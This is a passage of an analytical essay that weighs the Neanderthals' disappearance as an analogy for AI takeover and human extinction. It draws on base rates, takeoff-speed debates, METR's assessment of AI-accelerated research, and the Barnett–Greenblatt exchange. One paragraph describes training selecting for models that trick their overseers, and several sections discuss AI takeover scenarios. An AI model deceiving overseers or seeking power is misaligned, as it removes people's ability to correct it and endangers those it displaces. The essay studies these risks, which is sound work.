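Another objection is that human power may come from culture rather than individual minds, since humans talk to one another, store what they learn and build on it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this objection against the ape version of the argument. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, and calls each a "zero-to-one" difference. A species can go from having no science to having some only once. Later gains may be large, but AI could not repeat that first step because humans have already taken it.

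Vinding cites chess ratings as a reason to doubt that all humans are bunched together at one point on a long scale of intelligence, with AI destined to go far beyond them. A beginner is rated about 300, the best human ever reached 2,882, and he estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3,600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between champion and perfect player.

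But a small gap at the top can still be decisive. Under the rating formula, a 718-point deficit means the champion would be expected to score only about 1.6 points in 100 games. Chess skill also has a ceiling, because a perfect player cannot improve. Nobody knows whether politics or warfare has one, or how close people are to it.

Neanderthals are a further difficulty for Vinding's argument. They had fire, glue, skills that took years to learn and quite possibly language, so no zero-to-one step clearly separated them from modern humans, yet they disappeared. If modern humans caused this, a difference of degree was enough, perhaps only a few per cent in how fast the two populations grew. The argument makes it less likely that people would find advanced AI as incomprehensible as chimpanzees find people, but it is much weaker evidence that people would be safe from it.

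The evidence on Neanderthal minds also weakens the first premise, because no one has shown that an inherited gap in intelligence decided their fate. Neanderthals could still serve as a precedent for a broader claim, that any lasting advantage, including numbers or better connections between groups, can be enough for one population to replace another. That claim is better supported, but applying it to AI requires a separate argument that AI would have such an advantage and that intelligence would give it one.

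The culture objection also weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because Grace and Young's first premise already mentions coordination. If humans owe their power to shared knowledge, a single brilliant machine may be less of a threat than people imagine, but many machines that pass on what they learn could be a greater one.

The third objection is that a difference in capability does not have to end in extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. Control and extinction are separate outcomes, but the colonial record is not very comforting. Violence and disease reduced the Aboriginal population of Tasmania from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years of British settlement in 1803, although descendants of the survivors live there today. Colonisers also often had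 a reason to keep local people alive, because they needed them as workers and trading partners.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, Blake Richards and three colleagues object to the common suggestion that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also think that even if someone built a superintelligent AI, any path from there to extinction would pass checkpoints that showed when the danger was becoming more pressing. The Neanderthal case supports their first point, since it took particular conditions to remove the Neanderthals. It gives less support to the second, because a population can be well into a decline before anyone in it can tell.

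### "Sometimes" and "by default"

A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which examines when an AI would have reason to seek power in ways people do not want. Older arguments tended to assume that AI could take over the world easily. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh what it might gain from trying against what it might lose by failing.

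One participant had doubted that a more intelligent population would wipe out a less intelligent one, and another brought up the Neanderthals as a counterexample. The first replied that the second was confusing two claims. One is that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. The other is that, unless the two populations share values, the more intelligent one will generally develop goals that lead to the other's extinction. Such goals, like getting more resources, are called instrumental because they are useful for almost any purpose.

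The participant accepted the first claim but rejected the second, and added that the evidence for Neanderthals being less intelligent was weak. This is a fair reply, because a single extinction is enough to prove that displacement sometimes happens, but not that it happens often enough to be the default.

The hominin record contains too little information to establish how often contact leads to disappearance. Suppose someone starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After learning that both the Neanderthals and the Denisovans disappeared, that person should still think there is a 12.5 per cent chance that the true rate is below half. If the two count as a single case, the chance is 25 per cent. Even these figures depend on the assumption that modern humans caused both disappearances.

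Values also matter to the second claim, but nobody can know what Neanderthals and modern humans thought of each other. Competition could have driven the Neanderthals to extinction even if modern humans wished them well, as long as each group fed its own children first. Likewise, shared values would protect people from AI only if the AI not only lacked malice but cared enough to leave them what they need.

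A thought experiment from another online debate illustrates the same dispute. Suppose scientists brought Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than other people, and integrated them into society. Eventually they could defeat everyone else if they joined forces. The proposer did not expect the Neanderthals to exterminate humanity, even if their values were quite different, because they would probably not want to. The proposer wanted a specific account of why extinction would follow, and thought it reasonable to ask for the same about AI.

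The respondent said the discussion had been about takeover, not extinction. They thought takeover was reasonably likely but extinction was unlikely even after it, so the two mostly agreed about extinction. The Neanderthals in their discussion would also start out inside a society with laws, trade and friendships, which is very different from what the real ones faced in ice-age Europe.

### Choosing a base rate

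Another approach is to count past cases instead of relying on individual stories. Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, and use how often the outcome occurred in that set as a first estimate of its probability. Freitas-Groff (2023) did this for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He thought nobody had tried it before, largely because superhuman AGI has no real precedent.

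He gathered several sets of events that an AI catastrophe might belong to and used them to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2070 and how far AGI would come to control the world's resources. For the set based on species, he looked at what had happened to mammals and to megafauna (very large animals) when humans were the powerful newcomers. He described the work as rough, said it required subjective judgement, and encouraged readers to adjust the results.

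He estimated that the expected degree of AGI control was much higher than the chance of extinction. He put the overall risk to humanity's future, which includes a permanent loss of power, between the two. When a reader asked what he now believed, he said that, roughly speaking, AI might erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of the future. His own probabilities were all higher than those he had derived from his reference classes.

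A commenter suggested that hominins would be a better class, arguing that humans facing AI are more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths or lions, because the two sides would compete for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff broadly agreed but found the rate for hominins very unclear. It seemed roughly similar to his rate for species in general, so he gave the species class more weight instead of adding one for hominins.

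He also would not count a species as extinct in the relevant sense if it had interbred with the larger population of *Homo sapiens*. That could exclude the two clearest cases, Neanderthals and Denisovans, because both left DNA in living people. But excluding the Neanderthals entirely would be a mistake, since the genetic evidence suggests that modern humans absorbed only a small part of their population. Absorption should also count if the question is who controls the future, because a population that survives as 2 per cent of other people's DNA no longer decides anything.

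The result depends heavily on such choices:

| What one counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Five late archaic hominin populations, gone for any reason | 5 of 5 |
| The same five, gone after certain contact with modern humans | 2 of 5 |
| Populations that modern humans certainly met, now gone | 2 of 2 |
| The same two, if any lasting interbreeding rules out extinction | 0 of 2 |
| Modern human arrivals among Neanderthals that ended in replacement, including the disputed ones in Greece and at Mandrin | 1 of 4 |
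| Living great ape species whose survival depends heavily on human decisions | 7 of 7 |
| Mammal genera lost in the last 500 years | Under 2 per cent |

The last figure comes from Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, which also reports that under 0.5 per cent of all the genera in the study had disappeared over those 500 years. About three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands. But the period studied is short and recent. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues calculated in 2004 that Australia had lost about 88 per cent of its genera of large mammals in the last part of the ice age, while Africa had lost only about 18 per cent. Researchers still disagree about how much of this loss was caused by humans and how much by climate.

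Counting by genus also hides many losses, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does. Neanderthals and modern humans both belong to the genus *Homo*, so a count by genus would record no loss even though every archaic human disappeared.

Any of these shares must then be converted into a probability by a certain date. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of extinction between now and 2070. In one online debate about human extinction, a participant dismissed such figures because significant technology did not exist for nearly all of that time, and thought the fate of the other hominins was more relevant. If contact with a stronger population removes a species after 6,000 years on average, about as long as the overlap in Europe, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2070 is about 0.7 per cent. That is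 more than 150 times the first estimate, and it would be much higher still if AI could displace humans in decades rather than thousands of years.

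## How far the comparison with AI holds

There are too few past cases to give a useful probability, but the Neanderthal case could be a good guide if AI resembled modern humans in the ways that led to the replacement. AI could be more dangerous to people than modern humans were to Neanderthals because of its speed and numbers. But AI depends on people in ways that modern humans never depended on Neanderthals, and people decide how to build it.

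### Generations and copies

The two populations overlapped in Europe for 5,000 to 7,000 years, or about 200 to 280 generations at 25 years each. In France and northern Spain, they overlapped for only about 56 to 116 generations. That left little time for either population's inherited abilities to change. Even a gene that gave its carriers 1 per cent more children would have taken about 920 generations to become nearly universal. Skills could spread faster, but every child had to learn them from the beginning.

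AI developers don't face this limit. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run a thousand copies, each with everything the original learned. Developers can also retrain a model and give the new version to all its users at once. At two versions a year, 200 versions would take a century. But one round of training can change a model far more than one generation changes a population, so counting versions understates how much faster models can change.

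AI also helps to build its own successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this matters at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, the models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

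The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even so, the closest hominin counterpart is far slower. In the model by Gilpin and colleagues, culture and population also build on each other, but each round of growth takes as long as children take to grow up.

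### The jump from apes to humans

AI could also improve suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, disagree about whether the rise of humans from apes suggests this is likely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans build spacecraft while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. He took this as evidence that a modest improvement to a mind can greatly increase its abilities.

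Christiano answered in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that natural selection had not favoured chimpanzees for inventing technology or passing on knowledge, so they were much worse at both than an animal with their brain size could have been. Those abilities could improve quickly once selection favoured them in human ancestors. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so Christiano expects a mediocre version of any powerful ability to appear and affect the economy before an excellent one does.

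One reply on Yudkowsky's side is that natural selection never favoured humans for building spacecraft either, and that this ability was a by-product of others. Much of AI training rewards something narrower than usefulness, such as predicting the next word, so it too could produce abilities nobody intended.

Neanderthals complicate Yudkowsky's example. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans, and modern humans existed for some 250,000 years before they replaced anyone in Europe. Large brains did not quickly lead to dominance, and accumulated culture probably explains much of the later change. But 250,000 years is very short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animals have had brains, so Yudkowsky could still call the change a jump.

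METR's findings fit Christiano's view slightly better, because AI seems to be speeding up research while people still do much of the work. They do not rule out a later jump. The gradual change Christiano describes would still be fast. His test was whether the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one, and at recent growth rates doubling takes more than 20 years.

*Things usually end slowly* argues that because species and empires have usually ended slowly, people should worry somewhat more about long declines and less about sudden collapse. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points to Africa as a hopeful case, because large animals there evolved alongside humans and few of them died out. By analogy, people might learn to live with weak AI before they had to deal with stronger systems. But Africa's animals had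 more than a million years to adapt to human hunters, while people may have only a few years between one level of AI and the next.

### Numbers and dependence

In the earlier example, modern humans with a 5 per cent growth advantage per generation took about 4,600 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. AI could multiply much faster. If the number of running AI systems tripled every year and the human population stayed level, AI systems would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the combined total in a little over eight years.

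This count is rough, because there is no agreed way to count how many AI systems equal one person. Copies of a model are also far more alike than the members of any hominin population. That might make it easier for them to act together, but it also means a single fault or repair would affect them all.

The supply of chips limits the number of AI copies, and people pay for the chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Higher revenue gives companies more money for computing power, so for now AI multiplies because customers want more of it, and the growth would slow if they stopped paying.

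Modern humans did not need Neanderthals for anything, but AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, electricity grids would fail and AI systems would soon stop too. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would first need machines that could do all this work.

AI's dependence on human workers gives people a protection that Neanderthals lacked, but it may be temporary, since robots could take over more of the work. Until then, AI would depend only on the tiny share of people who work in places like chip factories and power stations. People are also coming to depend on AI. Once hospitals, banks and armies rely on it, switching it off could do serious harm.

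### What AI and people would compete for

Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same herds and used the same caves, but AI needs neither. In Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, Eliot Bush points out that machines do not need oxygen or organic food, and hopes that some possible futures leave people an ecological niche. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and some now live in animals' guts.

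But AI needs electricity, land, metals and usually water for cooling, which people also use. In the competition equations, even a small overlap could matter. Let M₁ now be the number of people the world could support without AI, and M₂ the number of AI systems it could support without people. A small human population could recover only if M₁ were greater than b × M₂, where b is how much one AI system takes from people compared with what one more person would take. Even if b were only 0.01, people would disappear if the world could support more than 100 times as many AI systems as people. Different needs therefore protect people only if the number of AI systems stays within limits.

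Bush worries most about competition between groups that use AI. He imagines two countries where AI does all the important work. One spends generously on its people, while the other spends more on resources and technology. If they start equal and the first grows by 3 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent, the second will be about 2.6 times as large after a century, and it might then take over. People could lose out this way without any AI being hostile to them, because looking after them had become a cost. Bush concludes that people should try to remain economically useful.

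*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* presents a more hopeful view. Barnett expects AI systems with goals unlike ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing governments. He argues that the world is not zero-sum and that specialisation can benefit both sides.

Trade creates more wealth, but it does not guarantee that everyone earns enough to live on. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors replaced most of them. People are better protected than horses, because they own property and can vote. Barnett's hope therefore depends on whether people would keep those rights once their work was worth little.

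### Designing a successor

The strongest reason to doubt that the Neanderthals' fate is a good guide to ours is that AI developers design, train and test their models, and can retrain or discard a model before releasing it. No hominin had this kind of control over its successor.

Developers might, for example, avoid giving AI a desire to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have this desire because natural selection favoured it, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Bush accepts that this may be true of AI but expects the first dangerous systems to combine machines with people, who could supply the desire for power. An example is a company with a human owner and AI staff.

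Training could also give AI values closer to ours than those of any rival species. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Barnett argues that AI's values are likely to be more like ours than aliens' values would be, because AI learns from human data and its makers will care a lot about giving it good values.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He calculated that a person reading one word fragment per second would need about 3 million years to read the training text of the largest models of the time. A future model might train for the equivalent of 100 million years, partly on poor-quality text, and then go through rounds of selection for good results. If tricking its overseers sometimes earned better scores, this selection would favour trickery. Barnett replied that evolution and upbringing also reward people for deceiving one another,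 and that he expected developers to find and prevent the worst cases.

Greenblatt and Barnett were closer than they first seemed. Greenblatt guessed that a future after an AI takeover would be 10 to 30 per cent as valuable as one under human control. Barnett put the value of AI built immediately without the values its makers intended at 15 per cent of that of AI with them. Both would therefore prefer developers to succeed in giving AI the intended values, and they disagree mainly about how likely failure is.

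The ability to design a successor protects people only if they also have the time and freedom to change the design. Even developers who see a danger may not be able to act on it alone, because a company that slows down by itself may fall behind its rivals. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was still conducting its review. Competition also limits outside checks, since Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers.

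### Merging with AI

Some Neanderthals have living descendants because they had children with modern humans. Altman proposed something similar for humans and AI in *The Merge* (2017), which also warns of conflict between two species. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome for people and had already begun with phones and social media. He wrote that it could go further through electrodes in the brain, or just through close friendship with a chatbot.

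The obvious objection to comparing a merger with AI to interbreeding is that the merger would not be genetic. Children of Homo sapiens and archaic humans inherited DNA from both parents and passed some of it on. Brain implants and friendships with chatbots are not inherited, so each generation would have to merge with AI again, probably on terms set by whoever controlled it.

The human part could also become insignificant. Suppose a person's brain and an attached AI at first contribute equally to their joint thinking, and the AI's contribution doubles every year. After ten years, the brain would contribute about 0.1 per cent, far less than the Neanderthal share of DNA in people outside Africa.

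A supporter could reply that inheritance does not have to be genetic. AI trained on human writing takes in human languages, stories and arguments. Barnett thinks he might identify more strongly with an AI copy of his own behaviour than with the human species. This kind of inheritance could count as survival if people mainly want their ideas to last, but not if they want living people to remain in charge.

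### Neanderthals in human society

Barnett proposed the thought experiment about revived, enhanced Neanderthals, and Greenblatt answered him. Neither expected the Neanderthals to wipe out humanity, and Greenblatt added that even a Neanderthal takeover would not seem very bad to him.

They may be right about Neanderthals, but AI would differ in important ways. Revived Neanderthals would need years to raise each child, so others would have time to notice their numbers growing. They would have a reason to protect the air and food supply because they would need both. They could also marry into other families, and within a few generations many people would have relatives on both sides. None of this applies to AI. But today's AI depends on people more than revived Neanderthals would, since they could run farms and power stations without anyone else's help. The thought experiment is a good argument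 against the view that greater power must lead to extinction, but it gives little reason to expect AI to behave as well as such neighbours might.

### Extinction stories and the fears of their time

People may also find the comparison convincing because it fits what they already fear. In *Neanderthals Among Us* (2026), the historian Peter Sahlins describes how scientists and the public have seen their own concerns reflected in Neanderthals. He applies this to theories of Neanderthal extinction in an excerpt from the book, *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* (2026).

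Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, also by Sahlins, describes a story in which clever newcomers conquer and replace a more primitive people. He calls it a colonial fable and thinks it still shapes accounts of prehistory, despite what geneticists have found. Nautilus' *Our Neanderthal Complex* quotes a 1933 museum guide that described the Neanderthal brain as poorly developed in the areas for higher thought and speech, which no fossil could have shown.

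AI is now one of these concerns. A Morning Star review of Ludovic Slimak's book *The Naked Neanderthal* begins with artificial intelligence before turning to the Neanderthals. According to The American Scholar's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Prehistory*, the historian Stefanos Geroulanos goes further than Sahlins and argues that claims about the deep past reveal more about the time when people make them than about the past.

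That goes too far for radiocarbon dates and genomes, which other laboratories can check. It is a fairer warning about explanations, because several can fit the same dates and genomes. Archaeologists have found little evidence that a more intelligent species wiped out the Neanderthals, the explanation that would best suit a warning about AI.
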